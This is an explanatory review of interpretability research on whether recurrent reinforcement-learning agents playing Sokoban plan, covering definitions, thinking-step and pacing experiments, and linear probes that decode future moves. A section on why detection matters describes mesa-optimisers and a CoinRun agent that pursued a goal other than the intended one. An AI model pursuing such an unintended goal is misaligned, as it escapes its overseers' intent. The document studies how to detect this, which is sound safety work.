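# Detecting planning in reinforcement-learning policies: what probes and feature analysis can and cannot show

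## What planning means in a trained policy, and the agents used to study it

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, and a training procedure adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers call the trained network a policy. Training does not require the policy to choose its actions in any particular way. The policy may have learned many reactions to familiar patterns, or it may have learned to plan, which means working out a sequence of future actions before taking the first one. Both can produce the same behavior, so researchers have started to examine the network's internals. Most of the detailed work concerns small recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target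 square.

Sokoban is useful for studying planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong push often can't be undone. In the position below, `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` the target.

```
######
#   .#
# @$ #
#   ##
######
```

The player stands to the left of the box. Pushing the box right would put it directly beneath the target but make the level unsolvable, because that square has walls below it and to its right. The player would have to stand inside the lower wall to push the box up, or inside the right-hand wall to push it back left. The solution takes six moves: down, right, up (which pushes the box up), left, up, right (which pushes it onto the target).

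A policy that pushes any box it stands behind whenever the push brings the box nearer to a target would lose here. A policy that works out later pushes first would find that none can follow the push to the right, and would walk round. But a policy that habitually avoids pushing boxes into empty corners would also avoid the mistake, without considering what comes later. One good move is therefore weak evidence of planning, and researchers need to define planning before they can collect better evidence.

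### Two working definitions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat plans as sequences of potential future actions. They require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. These conditions cover only decision-time planning, which happens while the agent is choosing an action. They exclude background planning, in which an agent practises on a model of its environment during training.

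Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate three things that the word "planning" tends to run together. A *plan*, for them, is simply a sequence of future actions. A *causally represented plan* is one that an observer can read out of the network and change by editing the network. Let z_t be the network's internal state at time t (all the numbers it currently holds), s_k a hypothetical state of the game at some later time k, and a_k the action the agent takes there. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model m, such as a logistic regression, meets two conditions:

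1. **Prediction.** The model recovers the later actions with sufficient accuracy: a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over all k > t.
2. **Causality.** Modifying z_t changes the plan in the way m indicates, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds after the edit.

The function m must be simple because a powerful enough m could solve the puzzle from s_k by itself, and its success would then be evidence about m rather than the network. The causality condition excludes policies whose later actions can be predicted without z_t. For example, if a policy always walks right when the way is free, its later actions can be predicted from s_k alone, so the formula holds even if z_t contributes nothing. But editing z_t would not change those actions, so the policy fails the causality condition.

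*Search*, the last of their terms, is a decision process that generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that any search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states an action can lead to, a heuristic for choosing which states to explore next, and a value function for choosing among the plans at the end.

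The two sets of definitions correspond only in part. The condition that an agent form plans corresponds roughly to prediction, since both require the future actions to be present in the network ahead of time. The condition that plans influence behaviour corresponds to causality, but causality is stricter because an edit must change the behaviour in the particular way that m reads out, not merely change it. The definition of a causally represented plan has no condition for evaluation. Only the definition of search does, and it requires a stronger form, in which the network chooses among competing candidates by value. Bush and colleagues accept looser evidence of evaluation, such as an agent avoiding or improving bad plans.

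A network can represent a plan without searching for one. Suppose a network has memorised solutions to many levels. When it receives the position above, it recognises the layout, retrieves "push up, then push right" into its memory and carries this out over six moves. A simple model can predict both pushes from this memory before the first move, and overwriting the stored "up" with "right" makes the agent push the box into the corner. The network therefore causally represents its plan. But it does no searching, because it retrieves a single plan and never compares it with any other. It also fails Bush and colleagues' condition on evaluation, because it doesn't predict the plan's consequences.

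Suppose instead that the network first drafts "right, then up", but the wall under the corner square triggers a signal that suppresses this draft, and the network replaces it with "up, then right". Bush and colleagues would count this as evaluating a plan. It is doubtful that this is search in the stricter sense, because the network revised a single draft and never assigned values to two competing plans. The real Sokoban networks fall somewhere between these two standards, so researchers who broadly agree on the data still disagree on whether the networks search.

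Researchers also use a weaker term, *look-ahead*, for any use of information about likely future moves or states to choose the present move. An agent can look ahead in this sense without representing a whole sequence of actions.

### Why a model-free agent might still plan

Some agents clearly plan, because a specific part of their program does the planning. MuZero, a game-playing agent, has a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, and a hand-written search procedure, Monte Carlo Tree Search. The search runs the model forward and selects the action with the best predicted long-run consequences. AlphaZero works similarly, but its designers gave it the rules of the game, so it didn't need to learn a model.

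A model-free agent has no such part. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the Sokoban agents that most later work builds on, and they used a standard method in which the network has two outputs. One is a probability for each action. The other, v, is an estimate of the reward still to come. After the agent has acted, training adjusts the weights in the direction

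(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t),

where g_t measures the reward that actually followed from time t and π(a_t) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. If the reward exceeded the estimate, the action becomes more likely, and if it fell short, less likely. No part of this expression concerns predicting what the board will look like next.

A model-free agent may still be able to plan, because "model-free" describes what the designers supplied and trained for, not what the weights have come to compute. A large enough recurrent network can in principle carry out a planning algorithm, including some internal model of the game's rules, and training may produce this if it earns more reward. Guez and colleagues based their experiment on this idea. Earlier model-free planners had architectures that copied the structure of a known planning method, such as tree search, whereas Guez and colleagues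 used a general-purpose network that had to learn any planning method through training.

They also noted that this was a problem for the usual definitions, many of which require explicit deliberation with a model. A deep network might learn to imitate a planner of this kind almost perfectly, and they asked whether a definition should exclude the network because its internal mechanism is different. Guez and colleagues avoided the problem by treating planning as a property of behaviour. Both definitions above still concern mechanism, and drop only the requirement that it be a separate, explicit world model. For Bush and colleagues, it is enough that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions in some way.

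The architecture therefore doesn't show whether the agent plans, and for some years nobody knew. *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes), raised the question of whether reinforcement-learning agents model their environment or are "a big bundle of learned heuristics". It proposed training and interpreting a small version of Guez and colleagues' agent as one way to find out.

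### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if that square is free. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves, so the player can't push two boxes at once. In the versions used for training, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 or 0.1 points per step, depending on the experiment. An episode ends after roughly 120 steps if the agent has not solved the level.

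Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method stays fast on every puzzle as the puzzles grow. Even the small levels used in this research can take a while to solve optimally. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a classical search algorithm, guided by the total distance from each box to its nearest target, and a single level took from a few seconds to 15 minutes on one processor. The distance measure may be part of the reason. In the position at the start of this section, it is the same after a first push up as after a first push to the right, because both leave the box one square from the target, even though only one of them allows the puzzle to be solved.

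The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released. Each level is a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, an 8×8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. The collection is divided into unfiltered, medium and hard levels. About 900,000 of the unfiltered levels are used for training. To make the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small agent whose memory they wiped at every step, and which solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this agent failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a stronger agent that kept its memory and selected 3,332 medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

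"Hard" in this literature therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which need not match what is hard for a person or a search algorithm. The filter behind the medium set is still useful because it removes levels that a small network can solve by reacting to the current board alone. This leaves a higher proportion of levels where carrying information from one step to the next might help.

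### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues named their architecture Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Nearly everyone studies the DRC(3,3) version, where the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times the network runs through them before each action. Each run is called a tick.

On every step of the game, an encoder made of ordinary convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The encoded board then enters a stack of three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels and its own weights. The layers update their states in order, each passing its result to the next, and one pass through the stack is called a tick. The third layer's output then goes back into the first, and the stack runs twice more with the same weights and the same picture of the board. After the third tick, a final block of 256 units takes the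 third layer's output and produces the action probabilities and the estimate of future reward.

Running three layers three times gives nine layers of sequential computation for each action. The state carries over between actions, so by the end of the fifth step of an episode, information from the first observation can have passed through 45 layer updates. An agent therefore continues computing while it stands still, and DRC agents solve more levels when experimenters give them a few idle steps at the start.

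The recurrent layers are ConvLSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network unit that keeps a running memory and controls access to it with gates, which are numbers that the unit computes afresh at every tick. The "Conv" part means that each square's update depends only on a 3×3 neighbourhood, so the memory keeps the shape of the board. In the notation of Taufeeque and colleagues, each layer holds a memory c and an output h, and updates them like this, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

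c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here i is the candidate content for the layer's memory, which can be positive or negative, and j, between 0 and 1, controls how much of it is added. The forget gate f, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept. The output gate o determines how much of the memory other layers receive. In most LSTMs o is between 0 and 1, but in this network it can also be negative, which flips the sign of what those layers receive.

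These gates differ greatly in importance. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed f at its average value at the start of every step, the agent's performance dropped by only 2.66%. Fixing the old memory c in the same way reduced performance by 21.28%, and fixing i, j, o or h left the agent unable to solve any level. So the part of the unit designed for long-term memory contributes rather little here. Most of what passes from one tick to the next travels through the output h and the convolutions that read it, which makes them the first place to look for a stored plan.

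With a 3×3 neighbourhood, information can move only one square per layer update. DRC networks get around this limit with pool-and-inject. For each channel, the network computes the average and the maximum over the whole board, mixes these numbers, and supplies the result to every square at the next tick. A fact about one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner almost at once.

These agents are tiny by current standards. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters. Roughly 0.8 million of them are in the final block, which turns the last layer's output into an action, and fewer than half a million are in the recurrent core.

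The two groups studied the same architecture but different trained networks, so results from one do not automatically hold for the other. Bush and colleagues' agent observes an 8×8 board with symbolic codes for wall, floor, box and so on. It trained for 250 million steps and solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent observes a 10×10 image with one coloured pixel per square. It trained for about 2 billion steps and solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels. The 2025 paper on path channels analyses this second network.

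### Activations, features and linear probes

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, unlike its weights, which are fixed after training. In a DRC(3,3), each recurrent layer has 32 output activations for every square of the board, one per channel, so the three layers together have 96 channels. Because the layers preserve the shape of the board, activity at a given position in a channel generally relates to the same square of the puzzle, although in some channels the whole pattern is shifted by a square or two.

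A feature is something in the activations that represents an identifiable property, such as "there is a target here". Sometimes a single channel represents the property. Often a network spreads it across several channels, and then the feature is a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations that is large when the property holds and small when it does not.

Linear probes are the standard tool for finding such directions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately, after the network has finished its own training and with the network's weights frozen. For each possible answer k, it computes a score

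l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The answer with the highest score is the probe's output.

One property Bush and colleagues probe for is the direction in which the next box to leave a given square will travel. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. If the agent solves the position at the start of this section, the correct label for the box's square is "up", the label for the square above it is "right", and every other square gets "never". These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers let it play out the episode and then label the earlier steps. With 32 activations per square and five possible answers, such a probe has 160 weights, which gives it little capacity to solve Sokoban itself.

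This probe is the kind of simple model that m stands for in the definition of a causally represented plan. The arrows it decodes across the board form a route for each box, and a hypothetical later position s_k determines which arrow applies. A successful probe meets only the prediction condition. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, extracting information from a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss a property that the network encodes non-linearly.

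### Why detection matters

Both Sokoban groups study a subject that is of scientific interest and also bears on a worry about AI safety. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimiser*, which Taufeeque and colleagues explain as an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Training selects such a system for the reward it collects, but the system could be pursuing a different goal, as long as pursuing that goal also earned enough reward during training.

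*200 COP in MI* describes an agent that learned a different goal from the intended one. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place, and otherwise played the game correctly. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The example does not show that the CoinRun agent planned, because a habit of running to the end would produce the same result. An agent that can plan, however, can work out new sequences of actions to pursue the wrong goal in situations it never met in training, where a fixed habit would more likely fail.

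If both goals lead to the same actions in training, behaviour there cannot reveal such a mismatch. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually identify a network's goal from its internals and correct it before the mismatch affects behaviour. That requires finding the place where the network compares courses of action, if there is one. In their 2025 paper, they claim to have found such a place in the Sokoban network and call it a mesa-optimiser. This claim depends on how one interprets the network's weights.

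## What behaviour alone shows

Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour and proposed three signs of it. An agent that plans should cope with new situations in a game that has far too many positions to memorise, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute its moves. The first two signs rest on the idea that the rules of a game are simpler than a catalogue of its good moves. An agent that has learned the rules and works out its moves from them should need fewer examples and be able to handle positions it has never encountered.

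### The original tests

Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on levels they had not seen.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), not convolutional | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
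| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet and the CNN are convolutional networks with no memory. I2A, ATreeC and VIN are designed to copy planning methods: I2A simulates possible futures, ATreeC is structured like a search tree, and VIN imitates a procedure that spreads values from square to square. All three did worse than the plain CNN, so a network doesn't need built-in planning machinery to be good at Sokoban. The CNN's 92% also shows how far a network can get by reacting to the current board, which makes a high score alone poor evidence of planning.

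To test how much data the DRC needed, Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was then 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. On levels with seven boxes instead of the usual four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and 34% for I2A in an earlier study.

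DRC(3,3) had clearly learned something more general than the solutions to particular levels. But Guez and colleagues also trained both DRCs to imitate an expert's moves, without any reinforcement learning, and DRC(3,3) again generalised better. At least part of its advantage therefore comes from its architecture, and an architecture suited to grid puzzles would also help a policy that relied on habits instead of planning.

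The effect of extra thinking time is harder to explain away. Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on 5,000 medium levels, replacing up to ten of their first actions with "no-ops", actions that do nothing. The DRCs then solved about 5% more levels, while a non-convolutional LSTM did not improve. Neither the weights nor the board change during the no-ops, so the gain has to come from the extra computation.

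### Six thinking steps

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated this test on the agent trained for 2 billion steps. They showed the network the opening position several times, ignored the actions it chose, and then let it play. These repeated showings are the thinking steps. On 50,000 medium levels, the success rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, describe the success rate beyond six steps as flat or slightly falling.

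The literature is inconsistent about the number of steps. The 2025 paper on path channels by Taufeeque and colleagues attributes the same 4.7% to Guez and colleagues, as the result of showing the first observation ten times. It seems to have merged two experiments. Guez and colleagues gained about 5% with up to ten steps, while the replication gained 4.7 points with six.

The net gain also includes some losses. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87% of levels that it had failed without them, but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them. It solved another 18.98% in both conditions but earned more reward with thinking, usually by finishing sooner, while on 5.26% it solved the level both times but earned less. A search that kept the best plan found so far would rarely lose a level by running longer, so the DRC seems to lack that safeguard.

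If the extra thinking steps help the agent look further ahead, they should matter most on levels that require long solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed before it first solved them, and found that groups that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions. DRC(1,1) also solves more levels when given thinking steps, but the levels it gains with more steps don't have longer solutions.

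They then tried another measure of difficulty, the number of positions A* examines before it finds a solution. This was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed, and the results were noisy. That is weak evidence against search, because the count depends on the distance estimate that guides A*, and a network that searched with a better estimate would find different levels hard.

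Thinking time also changes the order of events within a level. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without thinking steps, and the fourth sooner. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues infer that the agent without thinking time acts impatiently, pushing some boxes onto the nearest targets straight away and blocking the rest. In one level they describe, it starts with box C, and by the time it returns to box A, box B can no longer reach its target. With thinking time, it starts with box A and solves the level. The delay in placing the early boxes is good evidence for this interpretation. The figure for the fourth box is less reliable, because the agent never solved these levels without thinking time and so can have placed a fourth box in only a few episodes.

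The replication's DRC solves 42.8% of the hard levels and its ResNet only 26.2%, although the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. This gap alone doesn't show that the DRC benefits from thinking across steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared versions of both networks saved at different points in training, and found that a DRC and a ResNet that are equally good on unfiltered levels are about equally good on harder ones. The DRC is therefore better overall, but has no special advantage where planning should matter most. Either the ResNet also plans, within a single pass, or success on these hard levels is weak evidence of planning.

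### Pacing

The gain from thinking steps appears early in training, within the first 70 million steps. On hard levels it keeps growing, but on medium levels it slowly shrinks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent comes to find the medium levels easier and learns to take the time it needs on its own.

Every action in the standard game is an attempt to move, so a DRC can't pause, but it often walks in circles. On the medium levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 cycles, or stretches of play that returned the game to an earlier state, after removing duplicates. Most began in the first five steps of the episode. In one level, the agent walks up and down several times before touching a box, then solves the puzzle. When given thinking steps, it goes directly to the first box and plays the same solution.

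Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so a six-step cycle loses 0.6 points and reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%. Training should therefore remove cycles that bring no benefit. Two tests bear on the hypothesis that the agent moves in cycles to gain computation.

- **Thinking in advance.** If the agent paces because it needs time, then time at the start should make pacing unnecessary. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. For DRC(1,1) the figure was about 60%.
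- **Replacing each cycle.** Where the agent would have begun a cycle of N steps, the researchers gave it N thinking steps. In 82.39% of cases no new cycle began during the next N steps. On at least 60% of levels, the agent then went through exactly the same states as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps, which is as long as the median solution of an unfiltered training level.

The replacement test is the more informative, since it shows that for most cycles the walking contributed nothing that standing still would not have.

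Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' tests don't quite establish their conclusion that the network uses pacing deliberately. An agent might also walk in circles because its computation hasn't settled, so that it starts towards one box, changes course and comes back. Thinking steps would remove these cycles too, by letting the computation settle before the agent moves. In a level the researchers built with two equally good routes to a box, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to where it had started and went left, which looks more like indecision than a purposeful wait.

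### Larger boards

If the agent has learned a general method, the method should also work on boards larger than those it trained on. The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because they apply the same small filters everywhere. The final block, which chooses the action, only accepts a 10×10 board, so Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a linear readout that predicts the next action on a board of any size.

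The agent was tested on 23 published collections of Sokoban levels and did best on those that people find easy. It solved 86.9% of a set made for children, and 93.4% with two thinking steps. In another beginners' set, it solved 14 of the 19 levels that were larger than 10×10, but it solved no levels in several difficult collections. Two to four thinking steps helped a little on most sets, and adding more rarely helped further. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, while it solved another with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more.

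The zig-zag levels are a cleaner test because they vary only the length of the route. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right, through vertical lanes that make the path double back. It solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes, and failed every one from 16×16 upwards, though it still pushed boxes through some of the lanes.

A textbook search algorithm would need more time on the longer route, but it would not stop working at a particular length. The sharp limit therefore suggests that the network is not planning, but the network could equally be a planner with a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues later got the same network to solve a 40×40 level by scaling up certain weights. The agent can also fail on small boards. In one level it tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target, a mistake that comparing complete plans should have prevented.

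### More computation on other tasks

Extra computation also helps agents outside Sokoban. *On the Role of Iterative Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 tasks, including simulated robotics and grid puzzles. The network passes its state through the same block of weights N times before each action, so a larger N adds computation without adding parameters. Increasing N from one to ten raised performance by up to eight times on the harder box-moving and manipulation tasks, but only marginally on navigation tasks.

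They also trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. In one puzzle, the agents learned to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board and were then tested on carrying them to the opposite corner. The network with five passes succeeded 97% of the time, a ResNet 58% and a simple feed-forward network 37%. The ResNet had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. On an easier version of the puzzle, the ResNet succeeded 94% of the time and the five-pass network 96%.

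Ghugare and colleagues tested whether more computation helps only because a better agent collects better experience to learn from. They trained a second agent on data collected by a first. When the first used one pass and the second used five, the second did far better, so most of the benefit comes from what the extra passes can compute.

The timing of the benefit also resembles the pacing result. Ghugare and colleagues estimated how much reward the five-pass agent would lose if the one-pass agent took over for a few steps, and the loss was greatest in the first half of an episode. Their agent uses the same number of passes in every state. *Looped Actor* (2026) introduces a policy that can vary the number of passes. The paper also cites a finding by Anokhin and colleagues that in Sokoban, memory carried between steps reduces the computation needed within each step. The finding is consistent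 with an agent that spreads one long computation over several moves, as the DRC may do when it paces.

None of this shows that the additional computation is planning. Ghugare and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which a policy with too little computation can match the best policy in training and still fail on longer versions. The proof concerns only the number of computational steps, and would apply equally to steps unrelated to future moves. One of their largest gains came on Lights Out, where pressing a switch flips the switches around it and the aim is to reach a given pattern. The network with five passes solved 72% of the harder test puzzles, while the other two networks each solved under 1%. But the order of the presses makes no difference in Lights Out, and linear algebra can find a solution without comparing sequences of moves, so a network could need many passes for that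 calculation without ever looking ahead.

### Habits that need time

Bush and colleagues, whose own agent shows the same behavioural signs, ask whether DRCs plan or only appear to because they have learned complex heuristics. Extra thinking time can also help a heuristic. Suppose a network marks every square from which a box could never reach a target, and pushes boxes towards nearby targets but never onto a marked square. It can mark a corner without a target at once. A square beside a wall takes longer because it may be safe if there is a target or an opening further along, and information that passes between neighbouring squares needs several updates to travel the length of the wall.

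With more thinking steps, this network would mark more of the board correctly and make fewer fatal pushes, until the marks were complete and the benefit levelled off. Large, winding levels would probably need the most steps, and the number of positions A* examines would be a poor guide to how many. The network might pace if its choices wavered while the marks were still changing. Yet it would have worked out only facts about the board, not a sequence of moves. The agent's patience with the first three boxes could likewise come from a habit, such as filling the most awkward targets first.

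A better behavioural test would use pairs of levels that differ in a single wall, placed so that it matters only after ten or fifteen moves. An agent that plans should change its first push when the wall makes its usual solution impossible, while an agent that reacts only to the area around each box should not. But the network sees the whole board and has trained for 2 billion steps, so it may have learned to respond to such walls without planning. Testing on unfamiliar layouts makes this less likely but does not rule it out. An agent that fails the test may still plan, but not far enough ahead to take the wall into account.

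Search is even harder to detect from outside, because the agent carries out only one plan and an observer can't see any others it considered. An experimenter can measure how long the agent takes, but would have to know how the network ranks positions to predict which levels should take longest.

A causally represented plan, meaning a record of later moves that an experimenter can both read and edit, would distinguish planning from habit. Finding one requires access to the activations. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained probes to read such a record, and its predictions become more accurate both during thinking steps and while the agent paces.

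## Decoding future moves with probes

A probe can test only for a property chosen in advance, so a probing experiment starts with a guess about how a network might store its future moves. In Sokoban, what happens to a square at the next step depends only on the squares around it, and a convolutional network keeps separate activations for every square. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the agent to store its plan as a map, with each future move attached to the square where it will take place, instead of as an ordered list of moves.

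### Two concepts and their labels

They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the property already used to explain probes: the direction in which the next box will leave the square.

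The label is "never" if the event won't happen again before the episode ends. The grids below show both sets of labels for the small position used earlier, which the agent can solve by moving down, right, up, left, up and right. A dot stands for "never".

```
position    agent      box
######      ######     ######
#   .#      #·↑→·#     #··→·#
# @$ #      #·←↑·#     #··↑·#
#   ##      #·↓→##     #···##
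######      ######     ######
```

The agent's square has the label "left" because the agent returns to it on the fourth move. Labels change during the episode. After the first move, the label of the square below the starting point becomes "never" because the agent won't step onto it again.

Both grids show the same arrow on the two squares that the box leaves, because the agent pushes a box by stepping onto its square, which moves the box in the same direction. This is why the concepts record how the agent arrives at a square but how a box leaves it. When Bush and colleagues tried the reverse (how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives), the smallest probes did somewhat worse.

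The labels are known only when an episode ends, so Bush and colleagues first ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels. This gave about 107,000 steps, each with 64 labelled squares. They tested the probes on another 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels. The labels record the moves this particular agent made, including its mistakes, rather than the best solution to each level.

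### How accurate the probes are

The 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers in one layer's memory at that square after the third tick. It applies the same 160 weights to every square. The 3×3 probe also uses the numbers at the eight neighbouring squares, so it has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues compared both with baseline probes that were given only the observation.

Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure because most squares have the label "never". The published results imply that this is true of roughly four squares in five for the agent and nine in ten for boxes. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. F1 combines the two:

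F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the five labels. Suppose 90 of 100 squares are "never" and a probe always predicts "never". Its accuracy is 90%, and its F1 for "never" is about 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1). But it finds none of the squares with arrows, so its F1 for each of the four directions is 0, and its macro F1 is 0.95 / 5, or about 0.19.

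These are the macro F1 scores, averaged from the results that Bush and colleagues give for each label:

| What the probe reads | Agent direction, 1×1 | Agent direction, 3×3 | Box direction, 1×1 | Box direction, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Observation only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

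The 1×1 baseline does little better than always predicting "never". A single square has only seven possible contents in this version of the game, so the baseline can learn only one answer for each and could hardly have done well. The 3×3 columns make a fairer comparison. Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score, while the probes on the network gain at most 0.08. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the information about each square at that square, and they found the same pattern with 5×5 and 7×7 patches.

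They also checked whether the network stores directions or only which squares the agent or a box will use. Probes that predicted just whether a square would be used scored only slightly higher than probes for the full labels, so the network must store directions too.

Taufeeque and colleagues probed their own DRC(3,3) for nearly the same two concepts. Their probes read 192 numbers per square, taken from the memory and output of all three layers. They used hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they were calculated on pooled labels instead of averaged over labels. Bush and colleagues used simple toy levels only in the tests where they edited the network, although Taufeeque and colleagues say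 the probe tests used them. Still, good predictions on hard levels are better evidence that the network stores routes that are not obvious from the board, since even an agent without memory can solve most unfiltered levels.

The box probe also correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure covers only moves the agent made, so it doesn't count predicted pushes that never happened. It also comes only from episodes longer than 50 steps.

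In both studies, box directions are easier to predict than agent directions. Bush and colleagues noticed that errors in the agent's decoded path occur mostly where it walks without pushing a box. They suspect that the network plans the box routes first and the walking afterwards. A simpler explanation may be that the agent can often walk between two pushes by several equally short routes, and the label records only the one it took. A network could have a complete plan for the boxes before choosing where to walk.

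### What the decoded plans look like

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows for a whole board, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets, and often showed a complete solution early in the episode. These paths are more informative than the scores alone. A 1×1 probe labels each square without using the neighbouring squares or the other labels, so the coherence of the paths has to come from the network.

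They also followed the arrows from tick to tick in levels they had built to make the changes easy to see. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. This route would have blocked the corridor and left the agent on the wrong side of the box for the next push. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In another level, two boxes were initially headed for the same target, and the network then redirected one of them.

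Bush and colleagues read these changes as evaluation, and they compare the process to a search that works from both ends at once. The examples show the network replacing unworkable routes. But the researchers chose them to illustrate each pattern, so they don't show how often this happens, nor do they show the network assigning a value to each route and choosing the higher one. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions in their network, including a box whose predicted route ran down and to the right until the agent did something else. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed.

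When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the arrows moved to a new route in all five levels they illustrate. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five levels, and the network kept the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop revising them. A procedure that only repairs blocked routes would behave in much the same way.

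### How the plans change with more computation

If the network builds its plan gradually, the decoded plan should become more accurate with more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before it could act, and applied the probes after every tick. Macro F1 for both concepts rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the chains of arrows leading from the boxes also grew longer.

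*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of Bush and colleagues' work, contrasts this with a network that looks up remembered solutions, which wouldn't be expected to improve with time. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since a recurrent network could also take many ticks to retrieve a memory. The score is also hard to interpret because it compares the arrows at each tick with what the agent does after it finishes thinking. If the arrows at the first tick correctly show what the agent would have done had it moved at once, but the plan then changes, the first reading counts as wrong. A rising score therefore shows that the network is settling on what it will do, but not that the plan is getting better. The extra levels the agent solves after thinking are evidence that the plan does get better.

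Bush and colleagues tested the agent on a set of corridor levels. Each has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, a second target in the entrance, and a second box just outside. If the agent pushes the nearer box straight onto the nearer target, it earns a point but blocks the corridor for good. To solve the level, it has to push this box out of the way first. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of two squares and one more step (three ticks) for every four squares added, up to three steps for fourteen squares.

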